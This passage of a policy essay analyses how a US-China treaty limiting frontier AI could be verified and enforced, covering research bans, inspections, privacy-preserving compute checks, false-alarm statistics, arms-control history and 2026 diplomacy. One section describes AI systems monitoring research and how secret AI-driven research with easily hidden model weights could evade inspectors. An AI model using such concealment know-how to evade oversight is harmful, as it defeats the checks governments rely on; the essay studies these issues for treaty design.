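MIRI's draft restricts research for this reason. *The Closing Window* argues that any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need such restrictions, and it classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

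*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper by Aaron Scher of MIRI, lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with research limits but leaves open which research to ban. Most of these methods involve watching people, experiments and compute.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher would model their rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

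At known AI companies, inspectors could monitor experiments. An AI system could read all the code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would not see the rest. Companies could also register their research plans in advance and host full-time auditors. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

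Inspectors checking compute would focus on the code for training runs at monitored data centers, looking for methods developed since the treaty began. A secret team with a few chips might still invent a better method, but it could not use that method on a large monitored cluster without revealing it to inspectors. This looks like one of the most valuable checks, because it limits what a secret team can achieve even if nobody finds the team.

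A secret team could make substantial progress with few chips. Around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and inspectors would probably miss groups of chips that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Even so, Scher considers undeclared data centers the hardest problem in verifying research limits.

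A ban could still slow research a great deal without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If methods had been improving tenfold a year, and a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress (on a logarithmic scale), three years would bring a twofold improvement instead of a thousandfold one. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing 90 percent of them would probably slow progress by less than 90 percent. At a third of the old pace, three years would bring a tenfold improvement.

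### When AI does the research

These estimates assume that people do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. If so, a secret project would need few people who could inform on it.

The AI systems themselves would be easy to hide. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. A country that had trained a model capable of AI research could not prove to the other that it had deleted every copy. Hidden chips would also become more productive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make a model of given ability about three times cheaper to run each year. At that rate, the same chips could run about 27 times as many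 copies after three years.

Monitoring AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could use software to read everything AI systems write on declared chips and flag banned research. A treaty could also try to keep AI bad at research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

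Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed number of chips. AI would have to become capable of more research tasks and get more research out of each chip, both quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Using recent data, the acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of simulations.

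That figure is probably too high for a world with a working treaty, because the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments and training would slow AI progress, and a treaty would restrict compute for both. If the acceleration happened anyway, one country could pull rapidly ahead while all its chips were accounted for. If the two governments are going to sign a treaty, this is a strong argument for signing it before AI can do research alone.

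### Why inspections can be too revealing

An auditor who reads a company's code to look for banned research also learns how its permitted models work. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Inspections have to catch cheating often enough to deter it, but they must not reveal so much about the inspected state's military that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

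Suppose spying alone would catch a cheater 30 percent of the time, visits to declared sites would raise this to 60 percent, and free access to any building would raise it to 95 percent. If deterring cheating takes an 80 percent chance of detection, only free access is enough. But if free access would also show the inspectors how to cripple the inspected country in a surprise attack, its government will refuse.

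How much openness a treaty needs depends on how much a cheater could gain. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. The same should be true of AI. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would be a hundred times larger than anything MIRI's draft allows, but only a tenth of the size a 10^27 cap would allow. A strict treaty might therefore need inspections that neither country could tolerate.

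Arms control between the world wars fits the theory well. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. They did not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether they had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly armed it was. Large data centers resemble the warships in this respect, while small groups of chips and research teams are more like the aircraft factories.

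Iraq is a more alarming case. In the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that concealed weapons programs and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think the resulting uncertainty contributed to the war in 2003.

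An AI treaty could lead to the same misunderstanding. Beijing might keep inspectors out of a military data center to protect secrets unrelated to AI training, and Washington might conclude that Beijing was hiding a forbidden training run.

### The dead zone and the AI cartel

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how arms control works for technologies with both civilian and military uses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look much alike, so inspectors have to examine them closely to tell them apart. But AI is also deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination exposes many other secrets. An inspector at a nuclear reactor, by contrast, learns little about a country's conventional forces.

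Like Dodge and Hochberg's similar objection, the objection that military and civilian AI look alike matters little to a compute cap, because a cap covers both. The objection that inspections could expose secrets does apply. Inspectors at a data center may be close to intelligence work or a company's best ideas, and limits on research would bring them closer. As algorithms improve, smaller groups of chips become dangerous and research matters more, so inspections have to become more intrusive to provide the same assurance.

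Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to control AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards, which might require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or keep records that explain their decisions. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same standards to buy advanced military AI, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that buy civilian nuclear technology.

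Political choices can arguably create distinctions between military and civilian technology. Long-range missiles and space rockets once used similar launch sites. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easier to tell apart. Companies might join the cartel to sell to governments or to avoid losing markets. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

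The cartel could reduce some dangers, such as a government mistaking a civilian drone program for a military one. It would do little to ease fears of a decisive advantage, because its members could keep building more capable general-purpose models. Vaynman and Volpe also say that it would work only if reaching AGI first did not give one state a massive advantage and if secret leads were short. A preventive attack would be least tempting under those conditions anyway. Leaders who believed that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage would have little reason to settle for labels on weapons.

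### A register of data centers is also a list of targets

A register of declared chips and sites would help inspectors in peacetime and military planners in a crisis. Inspectors might also learn which power lines and cooling systems each site depended on and how it was guarded.

Satellites can already find the largest sites, so the register would reveal little about their location. It would reveal more about smaller sites and military data centers. A list of leading researchers could also be dangerous, since it would help a government recruit or kill them.

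Mueller warns that measures to reassure a rival can also strengthen it, and that risk applies here. If a treaty broke down, each government would know that the other had recent, accurate information about its AI industry. That could encourage a pre-emptive attack, especially by hacking or sabotage. A nuclear first strike would be a much less likely result, because a list of data centers does not show where an opponent keeps its missiles and submarines. Supporters of MAIM might even welcome the exposure, since each side could then stop the other if it cheated.

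### Checks that protect secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. The two sides could get closer to this by using a third party they both trust to report only violations, or by designing checks that reveal less.

The 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles limited what inspectors could see. The United States first proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself, so the two sides settled on narrower access. At a missile factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted missiles made there. American officials knew that some violations might escape notice but, according to Coe and Vaynman,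 considered the arrangement good enough.

Computers could do something similar for AI. Lawfare describes methods in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data. The other party sees only the result, but can confirm that the correct program ran on the correct data. The result might be the total compute a data center used for training, or whether any run exceeded the cap.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable entering or leaving a data center. Each device would compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. An inspector could later ask for the data behind a particular hash. The operator would send that data to a secure facility, which would check it for compliance without showing it to the inspector.

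*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes combining such devices with re-running declared work. Each side would supply computers it trusted, and they would compare the results confidentially. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, and engineers could add the system to existing data centers.

Hashes could also make a register less useful to an attacker. Each government could hand over a hash of every entry at the start, then reveal an entry only when inspectors chose it for a visit or asked about a suspicious building. It could not secretly change the list afterwards, and its rival would never hold the whole list at once.

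These methods are still at an early stage. Cankaya describes the system in a working paper and invites criticism from other researchers. A related draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, is labeled version 0.2 and does not cover undeclared data centers. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné (2026) is optimistic about mathematical proofs that would show that a statement about a training run is true without revealing anything else. But the field remains small. A May meeting on gathering trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them drew just over 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

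Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia sells chips with secure areas that keep data hidden while the chip processes it. But in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers it unclear whether the technology's security assumptions are acceptable.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data center that both sides had checked. The report finds verification less promising for some other AI activities, which face both technical and political barriers.

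Until such systems are ready, inspectors would need physical access. A treaty that began in 2027 would therefore start with the most revealing kind of inspections, when the two governments had little experience of trusting each other's inspectors. Better technology could later make checks at declared data centers less intrusive.

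## When cheating is suspected

Inspectors will sometimes suspect a country that is keeping the treaty. A Bitcoin mine can look like a secret data center, a clerk can lose the records of a chip shipment, and an informant can lie. If the two governments have no good way to resolve such suspicions, the treaty could cause a crisis.

### How much an alarm would prove

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country cheats in 5 percent of years. Inspectors catch it in 80 percent of those years, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of honest years. Out of every 1,000 years, the country would cheat in 50, and inspectors would catch it in 40 of them. They would also raise 95 false alarms in the 950 honest years. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be real.

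If inspectors cut false alarms to 1 percent of the years in which a country complied, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 30 percent to about 81 percent. If they instead caught all cheating, that share would rise only to 34 percent.

Missed cheating is dangerous because it can shift the balance of power, but a false alarm can lead one country to attack another that hasn't cheated. If the United States and China were watching each other and each had a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm in any year, there would be a false alarm about every five years. With a 1 percent chance, there would be one about every 50 years.

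How the two governments interpret an alarm also depends on how much they trusted each other beforehand. If American officials thought China cheated in 30 percent of years, they would consider the same alarm 77 percent likely to be real. Chinese leaders who knew China had not cheated might see the accusation as a pretext.

A follow-up inspection could settle most of these cases. Suppose inspectors find evidence in 90 percent of cases where a country cheated, and mistakenly find it in 5 percent of cases where it didn't. The chance of cheating would then rise from 30 percent to 88 percent if they found evidence, and fall to 4 percent if they found none.

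But the accused government might refuse. If cheaters refuse 90 percent of the time, and honest governments refuse 40 percent of the time to protect other secrets, a refusal raises the probability that the government is cheating to about 49 percent. That may be the most dangerous result, because a suspicion that serious is hard to ignore but doesn't justify an attack. So false alarms matter as much as missed cheating, and having a reliable way to resolve them matters most.

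### Who decides

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues sets out what a party can do when it suspects another:

| Step | What happens | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The accused government acknowledges the question within 36 hours and answers within five days | Any party |
| Review | Technical staff gather documents and hold closed meetings | The Executive Council |
| Challenge inspection | The accused government admits inspectors within 24 hours | The Executive Council |
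| Penalties | The violator accepts more monitoring, gives up chips or faces sanctions | The Executive Council |
| Force | A party hacks, seizes or destroys the violator's AI hardware | Any party with "credible evidence" |

While inspectors wait to enter a site, other governments may watch it and search vehicles that leave. Before using force, a party should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it can skip these in an emergency.

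Under the draft's rules, it would be easier for the United States to bomb a suspected Chinese data center than to inspect it. The Council acts only if Washington and Beijing agree, so Beijing could block the inspection, the finding of a violation and the Council's call for sanctions. But the draft lets a party use force without the Council's approval and does not specify who judges the evidence, so Beijing could not veto an attack. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, when the attacker could veto any finding against itself.

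The draft also makes accidents look worse than they are. It treats any unauthorized training that breaks the limits as aimed at superintelligence, so a company that went 10 percent over the cap by mistake would fall into the same category as a government trying to dominate the world. Any use of force would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. They would rather state openly when force is acceptable, both to deter cheating and to make the right to use force harder to abuse. They chose short deadlines, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting. That hope is reasonable if a ruling will come, but a two-member Council might never reach one.

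In the earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, the accused country would have one of the Council's 15 votes, and a simple majority could order an inspection. Eight other governments could then send inspectors into an American or Chinese military base, so neither country is likely to sign it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise. When one member requests a "challenge inspection" of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. In a council of two, an equivalent rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both members objected. However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so we have little evidence of how well the rule would work in a serious dispute.

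### Punishing a small state and punishing a nuclear power

Attacking a suspected cheater is worthwhile for a government if the chance of guilt, multiplied by the harm the attack would prevent, is greater than the harm the government would suffer by attacking. Suppose the cheating would do 50 units of harm and an attack would prevent all of it. Attacking a small country might do the attacker 5 units of harm, so an attack would be worthwhile if the chance of guilt were above 10 percent. Attacking a nuclear power might do the attacker 100 units of harm, so an attack would not be worthwhile even with proof of cheating.

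The calculation changes if leaders think the cheating could kill everyone. If they put the harm at 1,000, a 10 percent chance of guilt would justify attacking a nuclear power too. In the earlier example, the first alarm already made guilt 30 percent likely. A treaty that leaders saw mainly as protection against a rival would probably be hard to enforce against the United States or China, while one they saw as protection against extinction might lead to war on weak evidence.

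Nuclear powers have caught each other breaking treaties before. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of miles from where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed it. Moscow said the radar tracked objects in space. Washington made its removal a condition of new agreements on strategic weapons rather than bombing it. In 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down.

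The United States withdrew from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. Neither side attacked the other, but its limits no longer applied.

These precedents are encouraging because a violation led to years of argument and not to war. But the radar took years to build and could not have let Moscow dominate the United States. A government that thought its rival was weeks from a decisive advantage would have much less reason to be patient.

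### Embargoes and blockades as punishment

The obvious punishment harsher than a diplomatic protest but short of an airstrike is to cut off the cheater's supply of chips. An embargo might be enough to stop a country with few chips and no chip industry. But it would be a slow way to stop the United States or China, since both could keep training on the chips they already had.

Washington has also already carried out part of this threat by keeping its best chips from China. To add pressure, it might stop ships suspected of smuggling chips or restrict other trade. Either could lead to a confrontation at sea.

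Beijing's strongest equivalent would be a blockade of Taiwan. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows a party to intercept or seize large groups of AI chips to stop a violation, and the other parties promise not to treat measured enforcement as provocative. If Beijing suspected secret American training, it could argue that these terms allowed it to stop Taiwan's chip exports, even though the treaty is meant partly to prevent a blockade. The draft forbids using enforcement as a pretext for taking territory, but Beijing claims that Taiwan is already Chinese and could say the ban doesn't apply.

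The war with Iran shows that a blockade can lead to fighting. In April 2026, after peace talks had failed, the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran during a ceasefire. In May, Iranian forces targeted American warships, and the United States bombed military sites in southern Iran and Tehran. *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by September negotiators were discussing a phased deal to end the blockade in return for reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The blockade gave the two countries' forces a new reason to shoot at each other, although they had been at war before it began.

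### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Over the next seven years inspectors found and dismantled most of the weapons programs. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone. It also obstructed inspections, partly to protect Saddam Hussein.

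In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles when the war began.

The inspections disarmed Iraq but did not convince Washington that it had been disarmed. They probably did not cause the 2003 war by themselves, because many American officials already wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the September 11 attacks made Washington more willing to use force. But doubts about the missing weapons gave supporters of the invasion their main public argument. The inspections may have delayed a war in the 1990s but made the later one easier to start by leaving those doubts unresolved.

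An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem. Scher and colleagues would forbid governments from destroying AI chips without inspectors present, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. This would not help with chips that owners had thrown away before the treaty began. A government that could not document those would be in much the same position as Iraq.

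The Iraqi case also differs from an AI treaty because Iraq accepted inspections only after losing a war. China and the United States would be agreeing to them voluntarily, and either could resist an invasion far more effectively than Iraq could.

### Iran, 2015–2026

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China and four other powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, calling it the "worst deal ever," according to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*. A year later Iran began to back away from the limits. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, a technical step from the 90 percent that weapons need.

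On June 12, 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its obligations to the agency. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing nine days later.

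The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants but left inspectors knowing much less. As of November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025 or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

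The IAEA and Iran disagree about who is responsible for the disruption to inspections. In October Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, called access "Iran's legal obligation," according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency answered that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Iran does have the obligation, but the bombing did interrupt the inspections.

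On February 28, 2026, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, the United States and Israel attacked the country again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Lee notes in *Interim US-Iran deal leaves the thorniest issue still to be negotiated* (2026) that preventing an Iranian bomb was a key reason Trump gave for the war.

A June memorandum required Iran, at minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and waived sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). It left most of the nuclear dispute to 60 days of further talks. Trump said Iran had "completely agreed" to inspections, while Tehran denied having any such plans (CBS News' *Trump says Iran "completely agreed" to nuclear inspections*). Fighting resumed in July. By August the talks had stalled, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), and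 in November Trump called a deal to end the war unnecessary.

The 2015 agreement with Iran probably delayed the conflict for as long as both sides kept it. It collapsed because a new American president rejected it, not because inspectors caught Iran cheating, so better inspections would not have prevented the collapse. The June 2025 finding may have given Israel a justification for attacking the next day, but Israel must have planned such a large operation well in advance.

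The case suggests that an airstrike might not end a dispute about AI. A strike might destroy a data center, but inspectors would probably lose access to other sites, and nobody outside the country would know where the remaining chips had gone. The attacker would then have even less evidence for deciding whether to attack again.

### North Korea, 1994–2006

In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concluded that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program under inspection in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to producing material for bombs.

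The agreement survived a serious false alarm. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, North Korea let American inspectors in, and in May 1999 they found an empty tunnel complex. The visit settled the immediate suspicion without sanctions or force, although North Korea would have had time to remove equipment beforehand.

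A later accusation had a different result. In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret uranium program. Washington and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these did not stop North Korea's nuclear program.

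The 1994 agreement with North Korea helped avoid a war that year and froze the country's plutonium program for about eight years, but it did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. Washington may have made matters worse in 2002. When it punished North Korea for enriching uranium, it lost the inspected freeze on plutonium, which was then the faster route to a weapon. A government that caught its rival running a small secret project in violation of an AI treaty would face a similar choice. If it responded by ending the whole treaty, the rival would also be free to start training in its large data centers.

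In both Iran and North Korea, an agreement kept the peace for several years and then broke down. Chinese leaders might notice that the United States has not bombed North Korea since it built nuclear weapons. That suggests a country can break an agreement and get away with it if it becomes dangerous enough first. Each party to an AI treaty would fear that the other might do the same.

### Settling suspicions before they escalate

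A permanent joint body in which technical experts meet privately can help keep a suspicion from becoming a crisis. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up such a body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to discuss compliance with their arms agreements. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view. The Americans said the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but eventually agreed to change them.

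An equivalent body for AI could explain a sudden rise in a data center's power use or a gap in the chip records before politicians made public accusations. It would work best if it met regularly and any party could raise a question. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical staff would look into a dispute only after the Council asked them to, which would give the accused party a chance to delay.

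The accuser may be reluctant to reveal how it knows about a suspected site, because the evidence could expose a spy or an intercepted message. A joint body could agree in advance on what evidence would be enough for an inspection, such as a satellite image or a certain number of missing chips. The accuser could then cite a source it was willing to reveal, or ask for an inspection without naming a source.

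That last option requires an automatic right to inspect. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, gave each side up to 18 inspections of declared bases a year, and neither side needed a council's permission. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a party could demand one without the Council's approval, the accused country could no longer veto it. The limit would still discourage governments from using inspections mainly to spy.

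Inspections also have to be fast. The 2015 Iran agreement let five of its eight participants overrule Iran if it refused access to a suspicious site, but the process could take 24 days. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete eight consecutive training runs of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors who arrived afterward might still find the chips, but the training would already be done. Scher and colleagues would give the accused one day to admit inspectors from a list both sides had already approved.

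If an inspection were impossible for a few days, the accused could switch the chips off. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It requires this whenever inspectors cannot be sure what chips are doing, and inspectors must confirm that the chips stay off. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, shutting down 10,000 chips for ten days would cost about $7 million. An innocent government would lose very little, and the accuser would have less reason to attack immediately. If the accused refused to acknowledge a secret site, satellites could at least show whether the building had cooled down.

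The response could then depend on the strength of the evidence. In the example at the start, a 30 percent chance that the alarm was real would justify questions and an inspection. If the accused refused the inspection and the chance rose to 49 percent, a temporary shutdown would be a reasonable demand. Sanctions and the loss of chips could wait until an inspection had found something and raised the chance to 88 percent.

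The response should also depend on the size of the breach. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that discovers an illegal training run in its own country must stop and report it. It would be more willing to do so if the treaty promised light penalties for self-reported breaches. A company's small mistake would then be less likely to become a dispute between presidents. For larger breaches, the parties could lower the violator's training cap or take away some of its chips while keeping the rest of the treaty in force.

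Penalties could also take effect automatically, so that the accused could not veto them. The 2015 Iran agreement let a participant restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but Iran still did not let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites. Automatic sanctions are more useful for making a threat believable than for repairing an agreement that has already collapsed.

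All of these steps take time, which is safe only if nobody can build a dangerous model while the parties argue. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month, so a ten-day procedure could still stop it. With a million, it takes about three days. If a treaty let either country keep that many chips running in one network, it would need inspectors on site who could cut the power within hours, before the two governments had agreed on who was right.

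## Joining and leaving a treaty

Inspections and dispute procedures help only while a treaty is in force. The risk of a crisis may be highest just before the limits start, when both governments can still gain by racing, and just before they end, when both have reason to prepare for the next race. Since the United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on AI, most of the evidence comes from earlier arms agreements.

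### The rush before signing

The United States carried out 37 nuclear tests in the seven weeks before a testing moratorium began on October 31, 1958. In 1921, Japan had similarly rushed the battleship *Mutsu* into service a few weeks before a conference in Washington on limiting navies. American delegates wanted Japan to scrap the ship as unfinished. Japan insisted on keeping it, so the Americans completed two more battleships and the British built two new ones.

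An AI treaty could also reward countries for building up before its limits take effect. If it froze each country's stock of chips, a country doubling its stock every year could get a 41 percent larger allowance by delaying its signature for six months. If it capped future training runs, as MIRI's draft does, a huge model finished a week before the cap took effect might remain the best legal model for years. Training such a model could take only about a month, so developers would not need much warning. Chips that a government hid before inspectors started counting would be the hardest to find later.

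A rush to train before the treaty is signed could cause a crisis, because one last big training run looks much like an attempt to win the AI race. If American companies suddenly moved most of their chips into training a month before the signing, Beijing could not be sure that Washington still intended to sign, and would have a motive for sabotage that it might not have had before the talks began.

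Backdating the limits would help discourage countries from stockpiling chips during negotiations. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most countries' targets for greenhouse gases as a percentage of their 1990 emissions, so they could not earn a larger allowance by polluting more during the talks. An AI treaty could similarly base each country's allowance on the chips it owned before talks started, if there were reliable records. Backdating works less well for models, because a government could promise to delete one and keep a copy.

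The two sides could also agree to a standstill while they negotiated. They could check a pause on building data centers by satellite, but would need inspectors to check a pause on training. The moratorium on nuclear testing was an informal standstill, and it ended badly. On August 31, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It began the next day and exploded more than 50 devices in just over two months, a series that must have taken a long time to prepare. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

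### Building up in stages

MIRI recommends reaching its full halt in stages. The parties could begin by reporting incidents and then set up a register of chips. A cap could start at a level no developer had reached and come down as inspectors gained experience.

The drawback is that each stage gives advance notice of the next. A company that expects the cap to fall in a year will train as much as it can in the meantime, and an owner who expects a chip register has time to hide some chips. So the register should probably come early and quickly, before anyone knows how strict the later limits will be.

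Governments dealt with the ozone layer in stages too. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them only to research and cooperation, and binding cuts came in a later agreement. Finke thinks AI is advancing too fast for this approach, because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear while AI progress is exponential. Finke would therefore impose a limit first and settle the rules for relaxing it later.

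### How far diplomacy has come

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the two sides discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on September 20. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

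China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Economic officials on both sides at least have similar jobs. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. But linking AI to trade means a new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

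Xi's visit to Washington on September 23–25 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two governments announced plans to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

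The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials now use the phrase for AI in general, so their "superintelligence dialogue" is not a negotiation about whether to build AI far more capable than people.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an ambitious agenda for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Bessent gave a vaguer preview on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Trump had said in September that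 he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. He did not describe any way to check this. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The new rules make it harder for Washington to offer rented computing time as a reward for keeping a treaty.

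It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. A caption accompanying Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which the Chinese outlet Caixin published on November 24, still described the round as planned for that month. By early December, neither government seems to have announced any results from the round beyond what Bessent said about Shenzhen. A week before the Caixin article, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

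| Possible step | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify incidents | Agreed in principle, with no public rules |
| Share test results | Washington expects to exchange testing methods, which would reveal less than results |
| Cap training runs | No announced negotiations |
| Halt frontier development | No announced negotiations |

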